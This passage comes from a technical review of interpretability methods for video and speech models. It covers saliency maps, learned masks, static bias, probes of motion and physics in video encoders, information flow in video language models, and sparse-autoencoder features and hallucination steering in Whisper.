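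Many video models before transformers used three-dimensional convolutions, whose filters slide across the height, the width and the frames of a clip. Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition, works on them almost unchanged. Like the class activation maps used for time series, it adds up the filters' activations in the last convolutional layer. It takes the weights from gradients, so the network doesn't have to end in an averaging step:

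M(t, i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(t, i, j))

Here Aₖ(t, i, j) is the activation of filter k at moment t and place (i, j), and αₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that filter's activations. The map is coarse. In C3D, an early network of this kind, the last layer has 2 × 7 × 7 cells for a clip of 16 frames, so in time the map can only distinguish the first half of the clip from the second.

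In *Saliency Tubes*, Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019) used the class's output weights instead of gradients. They dropped the filters with small weights, summed the maps from the rest, and stretched the result to the size of the clip, forming a tube through the frames. They tested the method only by looking at examples. In a clip of someone stirring, the map for a network that processes each frame separately had bright regions in every frame, while the map for a three-dimensional network had them only in the frames with movement. Stergiou and colleagues took this as evidence that three-dimensional networks learn motion, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a few clips and two networks that also differ in other ways. In another clip, the map stayed bright where a door had been after the door left the picture. They thought the network was responding to the area of the movement,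 but stretching a coarse map in time could have the same effect.

### Passing credit back through the frames

In recurrent video models, a convolutional network turns each frame into a vector and an LSTM reads the vectors in order. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2017) traced decisions back through both parts. The method works like relevance propagation but ignores negative weights, so an input that counts against a unit gets no share of its credit. It also rescales the shares across all frames together, so each frame's total indicates when the evidence occurred.

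A contrastive version repeats the calculation with the signs of the class's output weights reversed and subtracts the result. This removes evidence that the class shares with others.

Bargal and colleagues tested the maps on clips from UCF101, a collection of about 13,000 clips of 101 human actions. They checked whether the brightest point in a frame fell on or near the person performing the action. It did 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.8 percent when they explained each frame separately. The contrastive version scored 39.1 percent. It highlighted the waves for surfing and the hoop for a basketball dunk. If the model recognised surfing by the waves, the contrastive map was the better explanation, and it scored worse because the test only counts points on or near the surfer as correct.

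### Subtracting a frozen frame

Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, tried to separate appearance from motion directly. They explained a C3D network's decision with a form of relevance propagation. Then they took each frame in turn, repeated it until it filled the clip, and explained the same class again. A frozen clip contains no movement, so its relevance should come from appearance alone:

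motion relevance = relevance in the real clip − relevance in the frozen clip

If a man's shoulder has a relevance of 0.5 in the real clip and 0.3 in the frozen one, the remaining 0.2 is attributed to motion. In a clip of pull-ups, the remainder was mostly on the man's head and body at the top and bottom of the exercise. The metal frame and a watermark had negative remainders because their relevance was higher in the frozen clip than in the real one, so the subtraction only approximates the relevance of motion.

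Freezing also changed the model's prediction. The model predicted wall push-ups from the first frame, a golf swing from the sixth, and a weightlifting move from the tenth and the sixteenth. Hiley and colleagues saw similar results with other clips but didn't report how often freezing changed the prediction across the dataset.

Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020) later criticised their group's method in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*. They objected that the model had not been trained on frozen clips, so its response to them may not explain how it processes real ones. Their new method uses the unaltered clip. It measures how fast the relevance at each position changes from frame to frame and keeps only the positions where the change exceeds a threshold. When applied to relevance propagation on 1,010 UCF101 videos, the new method raised the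 share of relevant positions that coincided with visible movement from 28 to 41 percent.

About 90 percent of the relevance was stable over time, and Hiley and colleagues concluded that the network relied heavily on context. That figure is a poor measure of static bias because it varies with the explanation method. It was 97 percent with Grad-CAM, whose map has only two time steps and so can hardly change, and 63 percent with a finer variant. It also depends on the threshold, which they describe as most likely subjective. Steady movement, such as a turning wheel, could also produce stable relevance.

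### Learned masks

Learned masks like those for time series also work on video, with any kind of network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, developed such a method, called STEP, which blurs the parts that the mask M leaves out. It minimises

λ₁ ‖sort(M) − r‖² + λ₂ ‖sort(M ∗ K) − r′‖² − f(M ⊗ X)

where f is the probability of the class and M ⊗ X is the partly blurred clip. The first term fixes the share of pixels to keep, as in Dynamask. The second is the smoothness term. M ∗ K is the average of the mask over a small ellipsoid that spans neighbouring pixels and several frames, and r′ is a target list that pushes the highest averages towards 1. If an ellipsoid covers 200 positions and the mask keeps only one, the average is 0.005, so scattered pixels are costly and the mask forms tubes that follow objects through the clip.

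Li and colleagues judged the results by insertion. They started from a uniform clip, restored pixels from the most to the least important, and averaged the model's probability along the way. For a three-dimensional network on UCF101, the smoothness term raised this score from 0.76 to 0.81. In the full comparison, STEP scored 0.80, Grad-CAM 0.74 and a random ranking 0.21. But on Something-Something V2, where labels depend more on movement than on the scene and timing should matter most, STEP scored only 0.39 against Grad-CAM's 0.54, even though its map is finer in time.

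*Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models* (Lin, Bao and colleagues, 2021) smooths the mask in another way. At each step of the search, the method splits the mask's gradient into frequencies across height, width and time. It keeps the lowest ones, which correspond to broad shapes that change slowly, and sometimes a few of the highest, which carry fine detail. Then it converts the result back and uses it to update the mask. A three-dimensional network classified 73.4 percent of the masked UCF101 clips correctly, compared with 67.1 percent when STEP made the masks.

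Smoother masks can be less faithful. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a noisy mask preserved a probability of 1.0, while the smoother mask preserved only 0.85. Both smoothing methods assume that evidence lasts for several frames and forms compact regions, so a smooth mask would hide a model's reliance on a single frame or a scattered texture.

### Testing a moving concept

Attribution scores one clip at a time. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, wanted to know whether a whole class depends on a concept such as a swinging racket. Their method, Video-TCAV, collects clips that show the concept and clips that don't, and trains a linear probe on one layer's activations to separate the two sets. The probe supplies a direction v for the concept. For each clip of the class, the method then computes

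S = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the clip's activations in that layer and h is the class score computed from them. A positive S means that moving the activations towards the concept would raise the score. The result for the class is the share of clips with a positive S.

Saha and colleagues made a static version of each concept by repeating a single picture of a player, a racket or a ball, and a moving version by tracking the same kind of object through real footage. In most layers of a video transformer, the moving concepts mattered more than the static ones, and in the last layer tested, only the moving concepts mattered.

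The concept test covered only one class, playing tennis, with 30 clips. The probe may also have learned to distinguish frozen footage from normal footage rather than to detect rackets. In a separate clip, Grad-CAM highlighted the tennis court but not the players. The concept test couldn't show whether the model relied on scenery in this way, because the court was not among the concepts.

### One mask for appearance and one for motion

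Vasu and colleagues use separate masks for appearance and motion. The appearance mask has a value for every pixel in every frame, and the method blurs the pixels with low values. The motion mask has one value per frame, and the method replaces each frame whose value is below 0.5 with a copy of the nearest frame it keeps. In a clip of someone pouring water, the motion mask kept frames 3 and 6 of frames 0 to 7, so the model received frame 3 five times and then frame 6 three times.

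The method searches for both masks together while the model stays fixed. Models trained on kitchen video often have separate outputs for the verb and the noun, such as "put down" and "plate". The search minimises

−log p(noun) − log p(verb) + size of the masks + roughness + (1/N) Σ Mₐ (1 − Mₘ)

where Mₐ and Mₘ are the appearance and motion masks and N is the number of positions. The last term discourages marking pixels in frames that the motion mask has discarded. The size term penalises a mask only for exceeding its budget, so it can shrink well below it. Models for Something-Something V2 choose among 174 whole actions and have no separate verb. For these, an extra term pushes the motion mask towards frames with a lot of visible movement.

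Vasu and colleagues tested two models on eight frames per clip. One was TSM, a convolutional network that shares information between neighbouring frames, and the other was TimeSformer, a transformer. These are the results for TSM:

| Dataset | Clips | Pixels kept | Frames kept | Prediction survives with only the kept frames | Prediction changes without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | 9,385 | 10% | 25% | 98% | 62% |
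| EGTEA Gaze+ (cooking) | 400 | 12% | 38% | 99% | 82% |
| Something-Something V2 | 200 | 23% | 22% | 13% | 62% |

They also ran a deletion test, which removes evidence step by step, from most to least important, and averages the model's confidence. Lower scores are better. On EPIC-Kitchens, the new method's motion mask scored 0.21, compared with 0.50 for the best competitor. For appearance, the scores were 0.10 and 0.15. The new method scored lowest in every comparison except appearance on Something-Something V2.

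The two masks separate what the researchers remove, but the model may not divide its work the same way. During the search in a typical clip, the noun output influenced the motion mask slightly more than the verb output did, whereas it would have had almost no influence if the separation were clean. The extra term for Something-Something V2 also builds in an assumption about which frames matter. The method can't explain actions that depend on sound, on something outside the picture or on more than eight frames.

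### How much comes from still pictures?

In the largest frame-freezing result among these studies, shown in the table, TSM kept its prediction in 98 percent of EPIC-Kitchens clips when copies of about two frames replaced all the others, but in only 13 percent of Something-Something V2 clips. TimeSformer showed a smaller gap, with 96 percent on EPIC-Kitchens and 41 percent on Something-Something V2. Since the architectures were the same on both datasets, this suggests that static bias depends heavily on the training data.

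The true gap is uncertain because the 13 percent partly reflects how few frames the motion mask kept. In a smaller test on Something-Something V2, where the mask kept 67 percent of the frames, TSM's prediction stayed the same in 47 percent of clips. The 98 percent shows that the model needs few moments, but it may still use motion, because two frames can reveal that an object has changed position.

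Vasu and colleagues looked for stronger cases by grouping cooking clips by verb. For "wash", the motion mask kept an average of 0.8 of the eight frames, yet the model remained about 90 percent confident. The model may recognise washing from the sink and the running water. The researchers call this a hypothesis to test, and it rests on only five clips.

Older models provide further evidence. Bargal and colleagues' convolutional network, which treats frames as separate pictures, reached 83.5 percent accuracy on UCF101. Adding an LSTM that reads the frames in order gave 83.3 percent. Lin and colleagues compared explanations of the video model TSM. A variant of Grad-CAM preserved more of the model's correct predictions than their own masks did (74.8 against 71.0 percent), although it overlapped far less with the people in the clips (17.4 against 74.6 percent). They attribute this to scenery that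 reveals the action.

Cutting a clip down to the action doesn't solve the problem because, as *TRoVe* (2025) points out, misleading static features often appear in the same frames as the action and may even belong to the person performing it. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) tries to correct the bias during training. One version feeds part of the network shuffled frames or copies of a single frame, so that this part learns the static cues and the method can separate them from the rest.

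### What it means to remove a frame

Freezing, shuffling and blacking out frames test different things. A black frame creates a sudden change that the model may process as movement. Shuffling keeps every frame but creates movements that never happened. Freezing the whole clip on one frame removes the movement, along with everything visible only in the other frames. If the plate comes into view halfway through, even a model that relies entirely on appearance will fail on a clip frozen at the start.

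This makes the pull-up example hard to interpret. The model may have relied on the movement or on other frames, or the still footage itself may have disrupted its prediction. Copying the nearest kept frame preserves more of the clip's content, but the picture jumps wherever the copies switch from one kept frame to the next. For "wash", an average below one means that the mask kept no frames in at least one clip. The method then had to copy frames that the mask had excluded, and some movement may have remained.

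Rankings of the methods also depend on how researchers remove pixels. Li and colleagues replaced pixels with the average of the training data and found that deleting random patches hurt the model's performance more than deleting those Grad-CAM ranked highest, although people found the randomly damaged frames easier to recognise. They concluded that scattered holes disrupt the network's predictions, and used only insertion. Vasu and colleagues prefer deletion because insertion favours large masks. When they made masks 12 times larger at a fixed precision, insertion scores rose by 16 to 61 percent, while deletion scores changed by only 9 to 12 percent. Both objections are reasonable, and the choice of test can change which method ranks higher. On EGTEA, a single combined mask beats the appearance mask by insertion (0.81 against 0.75) but loses by deletion, where lower is better (0.43 against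 0.27). The newer tests use blurring, which leaves softer edges than replacing pixels with an average, so holes may be less of a problem in them.

The evidence of static bias on UCF101 depends less on these choices. Bargal and colleagues compared accuracy on intact clips, and they made the maps that highlighted the waves and the hoop without removing any frames.

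## What is known about the insides of video models?

Researchers have to look at a model's activations to find out whether it computed the direction a plate moved, and not only its position. They have done this for video encoders, which turn a clip into activations that a small classifier can use, and for video language models, which answer written questions about a clip.

### From positions to events

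Nobody has a list of the concepts a video model might use, so Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, let the activations define them. They worked with each attention head's keys, the vectors that it compares with the query. Within a clip, their method joins neighbouring tokens with similar keys into about a dozen connected blocks of space and time, and averages the keys in each block. It then groups similar blocks from 30 videos by minimising

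‖T − TGC‖²

where each column of T is the average for one block. Each column of TG is a weighted average of blocks and represents one concept, and C gives the amount of each concept in each block.

Masking a single concept rarely changed the output, because other heads carried similar information. Kowal and colleagues therefore masked many randomly chosen concepts at once, repeated this thousands of times, and scored each concept by the average loss in the runs that masked it.

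In TCOW, a model that tracks objects even when something hides them, concepts in the early layers marked fixed regions of space and time. Concepts in the middle layers followed objects and picked out events such as collisions, and those in the late layers followed objects that had gone out of view. In a version of VideoMAE trained to classify actions, the most important concept for "dropping something into something" covered the object until it fell, then both the object and its container. The second most important concept covered only the container, which would help the model distinguish this action from "dropping something behind something".

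Synthetic videos with known object positions made it possible to check the concepts found in TCOW. The best concepts overlapped with the true outlines of containers by 73.8 percent, close to the 78.2 percent for the model's own output. For the tracked objects, the overlap was only 19.2 percent for the concepts and 36.8 percent for the model's output.

Kowal and colleagues also compared four models trained for different tasks and found 40 sets of matching concepts, one from each model. The concepts in a set overlapped by 17.1 percent on average, compared with 0.6 percent for all possible sets, but this exaggerates the difference because they kept only sets with an overlap above 15 percent. All four models had concepts for position in early layers and object tracking in middle layers. InternVideo, which learned mostly from images, lacked concepts for events. The method favours compact regions,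 so it would probably miss a concept that fills the whole picture, such as camera movement.

### Tools from language models

TransformerLens, the library for studying language models, had no equivalent for video until *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) adapted its conventions to more than 75 image and video transformers. These include ViViT and V-JEPA, an encoder that learns by predicting the activations of hidden parts of a clip. The toolkit includes sparse autoencoders for the image models CLIP and DINO but not for video models, so video researchers still have to train their own.

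Autoencoder settings used for text may not suit images. In CLIP, a good autoencoder needed about 500 active features for each image patch, compared with 12 to 74 for each token in GPT-2 small. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) describe a further difficulty with video in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. A standard autoencoder treats every patch of every frame as unrelated to the others, and if it keeps only the k largest values, features can flicker on and off between frames. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) nevertheless uses this rule to look for changes of state in first-person video, with 32 of 16,384 features active for each V-JEPA 2 token.

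### A strike and a gutter ball

An action classifier's label can leave out how the action ended. Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, gave a 12-layer ViViT two bowling videos, one with a strike and one in which the ball rolled into the gutter. The model labelled both "bowling", with scores of 17.0 and 16.5, but the distance between its activations for the two videos grew from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 in the last layer.

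Chereddy then patched single components from the strike run into the gutter run, and measured how much of the final difference each one restored:

recovery = ‖Δ_patched‖ / ‖Δ_original‖, with a minus sign if the two point in opposing directions

Feed-forward blocks restored 42 to 60 percent and attention blocks 38 to 54 percent. Chereddy concludes that the attention blocks gather the evidence and the feed-forward blocks turn it into the concept of success.

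The measure is too lenient to support that conclusion. It compares the lengths of two changes but checks only roughly whether they point the same way. A change of length 60 at an angle of 85 degrees to an original difference of length 100 would count as 60 percent recovery, although it moves the activations only about 5 percent of the way along that difference. The gap between the two kinds of block was also small in most layers, and in layer 10 attention restored more.

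A larger problem is that the two videos differ in many ways besides the result. A linear probe separated the two runs perfectly from the first layer on, which Chereddy rightly attributes to superficial differences. The later layers could be amplifying some of these differences. Chereddy acknowledges that the circuit may depend on features of this pair, such as the background. The experiment shows that the model represents two clips with the same label differently, but not that it represents success.

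Yang and colleagues provide broader evidence that encoders carry information about outcomes. One task in their study of attention heads was to distinguish completed actions from failed or pretended ones, using 500 videos of each. Removing a quarter of V-JEPA's heads lowered accuracy by 19.3 points. Because the task had only two possible answers, a drop that large means the intact model's activations must have supported accuracy well above chance.

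### Speed, direction and plausibility

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined what encoders represent about movement. They trained probes on every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of the largest VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. One set of videos matched each possible event with an impossible one, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. The other set showed a single simulated ball whose speed and direction the researchers controlled.

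Probes could read a ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction became readable only about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, accuracy at telling possible from impossible events in V-JEPA 2 jumped from about 50 percent to between 85 and 95 percent. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output, so examining only the last layer would underestimate what the model had represented. The jump occurred in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but not reliably in the smaller ones.

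Joseph and colleagues found no sign that video models compute an object's direction once and reuse it to judge whether an event is possible, as a physics simulator would. The part of the activation space that separates possible from impossible events overlapped with the part for direction by 7 to 13 percent, no more than random parts would.

The representation of direction was also complicated. A single number represents an angle badly because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. Using the sine and cosine of the angle solves this by placing directions on a circle. Joseph and colleagues found units that preferred different directions and together formed such a circle, but this was only part of the representation. They trained a probe to read the ball's direction, removed the direction in activation space that the probe had used, and trained another.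 They had to repeat this 40 to 50 times before the ball's direction was no longer readable.

Changing the activations along one of these probe directions left the decoded angle more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing them along all the directions together brought it within half a degree. This is good evidence that the information is highly redundant, but weaker evidence about how the encoder uses it, because the researchers measured success by what could be decoded, and changing everything the probes read should change their outputs.

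They tested the encoder's own computation by suppressing attention between nearby tokens in the layers where direction appears:

| Attention suppressed | Direction of the ball (R²) | Possible or impossible? | Classifying still images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Both, with different limits | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

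Short-range attention clearly matters for both physics tasks and hardly at all for still images. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared mechanism. But the table also shows that suppressing attention nearby in time reduced the judgment of possible events almost to guessing but left direction fairly readable, while the combined setting had nearly the reverse effect. The two tasks may therefore use different short-range heads in the same layers.

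### Motion or a series of positions?

A probe might decode direction of motion from features that encode only position. For example, if an encoder has one feature for "ball on the right" and another for "ball in the middle", their activity over time is enough to work out that the ball moved left. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) raise this objection to the physics study in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* and propose a test that such position features cannot pass.

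They made 3,000 videos of a white ball on a grey background and started the balls over an area larger than the screen. In every frame, the ball is then equally likely to be anywhere on the screen, so a feature that depends only on its position has the same average activation in every frame. For each video, the test computes

C = (1/T) Σₜ (ψₜ − ψ̄)(τₜ − τ̄)

where ψₜ is the feature's activation at the ball in frame t, τₜ is a property of the motion such as speed, and the bars are averages over the T frames. Suppose the ball's speed is 1, 2 and 3 in three frames. A position feature that averages 4 in each frame gives an average C of (−4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 0. A feature that averages 4, 5 and 6 gives (−4 + 0 + 6)/3 = 0.67. If the average of C over many videos is reliably different from zero, the feature must use more than the current position.

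Li and colleagues applied the test to each number in the last layer's activations and identified 70 percent as sensitive to motion in VideoMAE, 56 percent in TimeSformer and 29 percent in V-JEPA 2. They identified none in DINOv2, which processes each frame separately and cannot represent motion. This settles the objection for these three video encoders in general, but not for the particular probes in the physics study. The test doesn't show which kind of motion a feature represents, and a feature that passes may also respond to appearance.

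The next question is whether classifiers built on these encoders need the motion features. Li and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, found the features that passed the test, and erased their directions from the activations. They then measured accuracy on Something-Something V2, the dataset whose labels depend heavily on movement:

| Model | Intact | Motion features erased | Static features erased | Random features erased |
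|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, trained on this dataset | 62.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 49.5% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

VideoMAE was the only model in which erasing motion features did the most damage. The test may have missed features for kinds of motion that a single ball cannot show, such as folding or tearing. The final classifier may also infer movement by combining static features from different frames. Image models such as DINOv2 do respectably on this dataset that way. The static bias found with heatmaps can therefore occur even in a model that represents motion.

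### Heads that matter together

Yang and colleagues measured the importance of individual attention heads in V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2, which have 384 heads each. Removing one head usually changes little, so they removed a random quarter of the heads in each of 3,000 trials, replacing each removed head's output with its average. A head's importance is the average loss of accuracy in the trials that removed it. They trained a new linear classifier after every removal, so a loss of accuracy means the information had become harder to read from the activations, not just that an old classifier had stopped working.

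Removing the most important quarter of V-JEPA's heads lowered accuracy on ten kinds of action by 34.3 points. It also lowered accuracy on tasks that were not used to rank the heads, by 30.6 points for recognising activities with musical instruments and 31.1 for telling left from right. In the other three encoders, removing the top quarter lowered accuracy by between 24 and 28 points on actions and also lowered it on every other task. Some heads are therefore generally useful, which is among the better replicated findings about video encoders. The rankings were less consistent across tasks. When Yang and colleagues ranked the heads separately for actions and for instruments, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.61 in V-JEPA but only 0.17 in VideoMAE V2.

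Yang and colleagues raised V-JEPA's accuracy on actions by 3.9 points by removing the least important quarter of its heads. This could mean that these heads add noise, but the test set had only 280 videos, so the gain amounts to 11 more correct answers. They also seem to have ranked the heads by accuracy on those same videos, which would make a gain more likely. In V-JEPA 2, removing the bottom quarter raised accuracy on actions by 12.9 points and left accuracy on instruments unchanged. Kowal and colleagues avoided this risk by ranking VideoMAE's heads on training videos and testing on others. Removing a third of the heads raised accuracy on six classes of spilling from 37.1 to 41.4 percent, though they had chosen which heads to remove specifically for those classes.

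The importance of individual heads poorly predicted the effect of removing a group of them. Yang and colleagues measured the distance in the picture between the tokens each head connects. Removing the quarter of heads with the shortest range lowered V-JEPA's score by 43.6 points, while removing the individually most important quarter lowered it by 34.3. This may be because importance was measured by removing heads at random. Each random trial left about three quarters of the short-range heads in place, and those could presumably do the work of the missing ones, whereas removing all the short-range heads left none to do it.

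Short-range heads can also connect distant parts of a clip by passing information along from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues slightly changed the token at the centre of a clip and measured the response at the edge of the frame. In the early layers, the response was stronger when they kept only the long-range half of the heads, but in later layers it was stronger when they kept only the short-range half.

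Much of what these short-range heads do seems to resemble the fixed filters of a convolutional network. Yang and colleagues gave each short-range head one fixed attention pattern, the same for every video, and recovered 56 percent of the lost accuracy. Fixed patterns recovered only 27 percent for the individually most important heads. The detailed experiments on range were on V-JEPA, and only some tasks in the other three encoders showed a similar sensitivity. However, the suppression experiment in the physics study, which used a different method and different tasks, also supports the importance of short-range attention.

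These results may not carry over to video generators. A diffusion model produces a clip by removing noise in many steps, so its representation of the clip is spread over many passes through the network. Joseph and colleagues excluded diffusion models from the physics study for this reason, and caution that these models may represent motion differently.

### From frames to words to the answer

A video language model has a vision encoder that turns frames into tokens, and a language model that reads those tokens followed by the question. Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, traced how information moves between tokens by blocking attention. If preventing later tokens from attending to earlier ones in certain layers makes the answer worse, information must normally pass between those tokens in those layers. Their main model was a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT that they had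 trained further on video, and it received eight frames per clip.

Information moves through the model in the same order across five kinds of question. In the early and middle layers, it passes between tokens from different frames and to the words of the question. In multiple-choice questions, it gathers mainly at the words of the correct option. In the middle and late layers, it passes from the question's words to the last position, where the model produces its answer. The probability of the correct option rises abruptly from about layer 20 of 32.

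Kim and colleagues then blocked attention between frames in the first half of the model's layers and tested it only on questions it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 61 percent on counting moving objects, 45 percent on direction of movement, and 18 to 24 percent on the order of actions or scenes. In one example, the model changed its answer about a purple sphere from moving right to moving left. The questions about order had two options, so guessing would have lowered accuracy by about 50 percent. The model therefore still answered most of them correctly without comparing frames in its early layers.

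The identified routes make up 42 percent of the connections. Blocking all other connections lowered accuracy on TVBench, a test of understanding events over time, from 51.5 to 51.2 percent, while blocking the same number at random lowered it to 40.1 percent. Results were similar in three other models.

Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, ran related experiments on four more models. They too found that the necessary information passes from the video to the text early on, since blocking the text's access to the video after about 60 percent of the layers made little difference. The order of the stages is thus well supported by two research groups' experiments on eight models. *CircuitProbe* (2025) adds that LLaVA-NeXT models use the general context of a scene in the early to middle layers and details of particular objects later.

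The two groups disagree about attention between frames. Gou and colleagues found that blocking it did far less harm than blocking attention from the text to the video, and concluded that the models rely mainly on the text to retrieve what they need. But blocking all attention from text to video was bound to do more harm, because it leaves a model with no access to the clip. When only attention between frames is blocked, the text can still attend to each frame and combine the results. The groups' questions also differed, since Kim and colleagues used a benchmark designed so that a static scene would not reveal the answer, while Gou and colleagues used general ones. Attention between frames probably matters most when the answer depends on movement.

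### How much comes from the text?

A model can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions about a video without seeing it. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, tested six models on four sets of questions by hiding the video, the question or the answer options. On EgoSchema, which uses three-minute first-person clips, LLaVA-Video answered 72 percent of questions correctly. With the video blacked out, it answered 46 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Hiding the question instead raised its accuracy to 76 percent, so the model was apparently matching the video to the most suitable option. The second strongest model, VideoLLaMA3, fell from 70 to 44 percent without the video and to 64 percent without the question.

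Pollard and Wray also calculated Shapley values for every frame and every word. Single frames received much lower values than single words, and they conclude that the models make too little use of video. The low values are weak evidence for this, because neighbouring frames share credit, just as neighbouring heart-rate readings do. VideoLLaMA3 received up to 180 frames, so each would have a small value even if the video as a whole were decisive. The masking results are more direct evidence. With text alone, these models do considerably better than guessing, but the video adds about 26 points for both models on EgoSchema.

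Those figures come from 50 questions, so each question counts for two points. They also depend on how the test is built. When Pollard and Wray added ten wrong options to each EgoSchema question, hiding the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's score by 40 points instead of 26. On LVBench, which uses videos about an hour long, the loss fell from 20 points to 15. Some of the apparent reliance on text therefore comes from short lists of options that are easy to narrow down, and a model may rely on the text in one benchmark and the video in another.

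## What about speech, sound and robot actions?

The 2020 count included only two speech models. Researchers have since applied the tools built for language models to speech recognisers, language models that accept sound, and robot controllers. As with video, they often try to find out whether a model that gives a wrong answer lacked the information or had it but didn't use it.

### Features in speech recognition

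Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, has an encoder that turns a recording into activations and a decoder that writes the transcript. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of a small version of Whisper. They did the same for HuBERT, an encoder that learns by predicting hidden stretches of speech. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features.

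Some features responded to laughter, sighs or sneezes, and two in HuBERT marked the beginning and end of speech. The best feature for whispering had an F1 score of 0.6, but no single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds. Other features responded to phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. The researchers labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the moments when the feature was active. In Whisper, at least one active feature had the right label at 92 percent of the moments tested. This test is lenient because many features can be active at once and wrong labels are not penalized.

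Speech concepts seem to be spread over many features. Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features, about 19 percent of the dictionary, to erase the spoken letter A. Other vowels stayed recognisable until the team had removed more than 27 percent. In language models, removing a few dozen features can erase a concept such as gender.

The features also depend on the training run. A second autoencoder with a different random start reproduced about 70 percent of the features in HuBERT's tenth layer but only 7 percent in its first. The paper's summary that over half of the features are stable therefore holds only for the later layers. Only 3 percent of the features in HuBERT's last layer had a match in Whisper.

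Ordinary autoencoders don't separate what someone says from how they say it. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that sorts features into two groups during training. Probes predict phonemes better from one group, and the speaker's identity and emotion better from the other.

### Invented transcripts

Whisper sometimes writes fluent text for recordings that contain only noise. Its filter for such cases discards a segment if the model assigns a low probability both to the presence of speech and to the words it produced. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), the small Whisper model's filter let through 72.6 percent of nearly 27,000 non-speech recordings.

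The researchers trained a classifier to predict these failures from the autoencoder's features, picked the 25 most informative features and shifted them:

z′ = z + α s ⊙ z̄

Here z holds the feature activations, z̄ holds their usual averages, and α sets the strength of the change. Each entry in s is −1 for a chosen feature that predicts failure, +1 for a chosen feature that predicts success, and 0 for all others. With α = 3, a failure feature that averages 0.4 falls by 1.2. For comparison, they added an ordinary direction, the difference between the average activations for recordings the filter caught and those it missed.

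| Change to Whisper small | Noise accepted as speech | Word errors, English audiobooks | Character errors, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 3.5% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary direction, three layers | 40.6% | 5.0% | 39.7% |
| 25 features, last layer | 14.1% | 4.5% | 93.0% |
| 25 features, first layer | 0.9% | 124% | 128% |

The version in the last row accepts almost no noise but can't transcribe speech either, so the first column isn't enough on its own. (Error rates can exceed 100 percent because invented words count as errors.) Steering the last layer works well for English but ruins Mandarin transcription. Most of the damage probably came from shifting the features, some of which Mandarin may need, because passing activations through the autoencoder without steering raised the Mandarin error rate only to 36 percent, averaged over layers. Aparin and colleagues instead attribute the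 damage to the lack of Chinese speech in the autoencoder's training data.

A simpler repair works about as well as feature steering. In the larger Whisper large-v3, an earlier method switched off a few attention heads in the decoder and cut the share of city noise accepted as speech from 96 to 24 percent. The best feature steering reached 20 percent, with similar damage to the transcription of clear English speech. Retraining those heads instead of switching them off reached 16 percent and left English almost intact. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) studied another kind of error, in which a recogniser repeats itself, and used activation patching to trace it to particular interactions between encoder and decoder.

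### Tone of voice

A language model that accepts sound usually has an audio encoder, a connecting layer and a text model that writes the answer. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, traced tone of voice through all three parts. They used recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including happy, sad, whispered and laughing. They trained probes to identify the style from activations, testing each probe on a speaker left out of its training data, and then asked each model to describe the tone. Random guessing would be right 14 percent of the time.

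| Model | Probe, audio encoder | Probe, last layer | Model's own answer | Own answer, whispered speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85% | 74% | 54% | 94% |
| Chroma | 85% | 60% | 23% | 15% |

In Qwen2-Audio, the tone is still readable at the last layer, so the model has the information but doesn't use it. Qwen2.5-Omni loses part of this information before the last layer, and Chroma loses more.

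The gap between probes and answers is somewhat exaggerated, because the probes learned the seven labels, while the models answered freely and a keyword list sorted their answers. Qwen2.5-Omni described one sad recording as "sleepy", which counted as wrong although it fits a slow, quiet voice. But vocabulary can't explain Qwen2-Audio's score of 1 percent on whispering, because the prompt gave "whispering" as an example.

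Koduru and colleagues also measured whether the answers followed the words or the voice:

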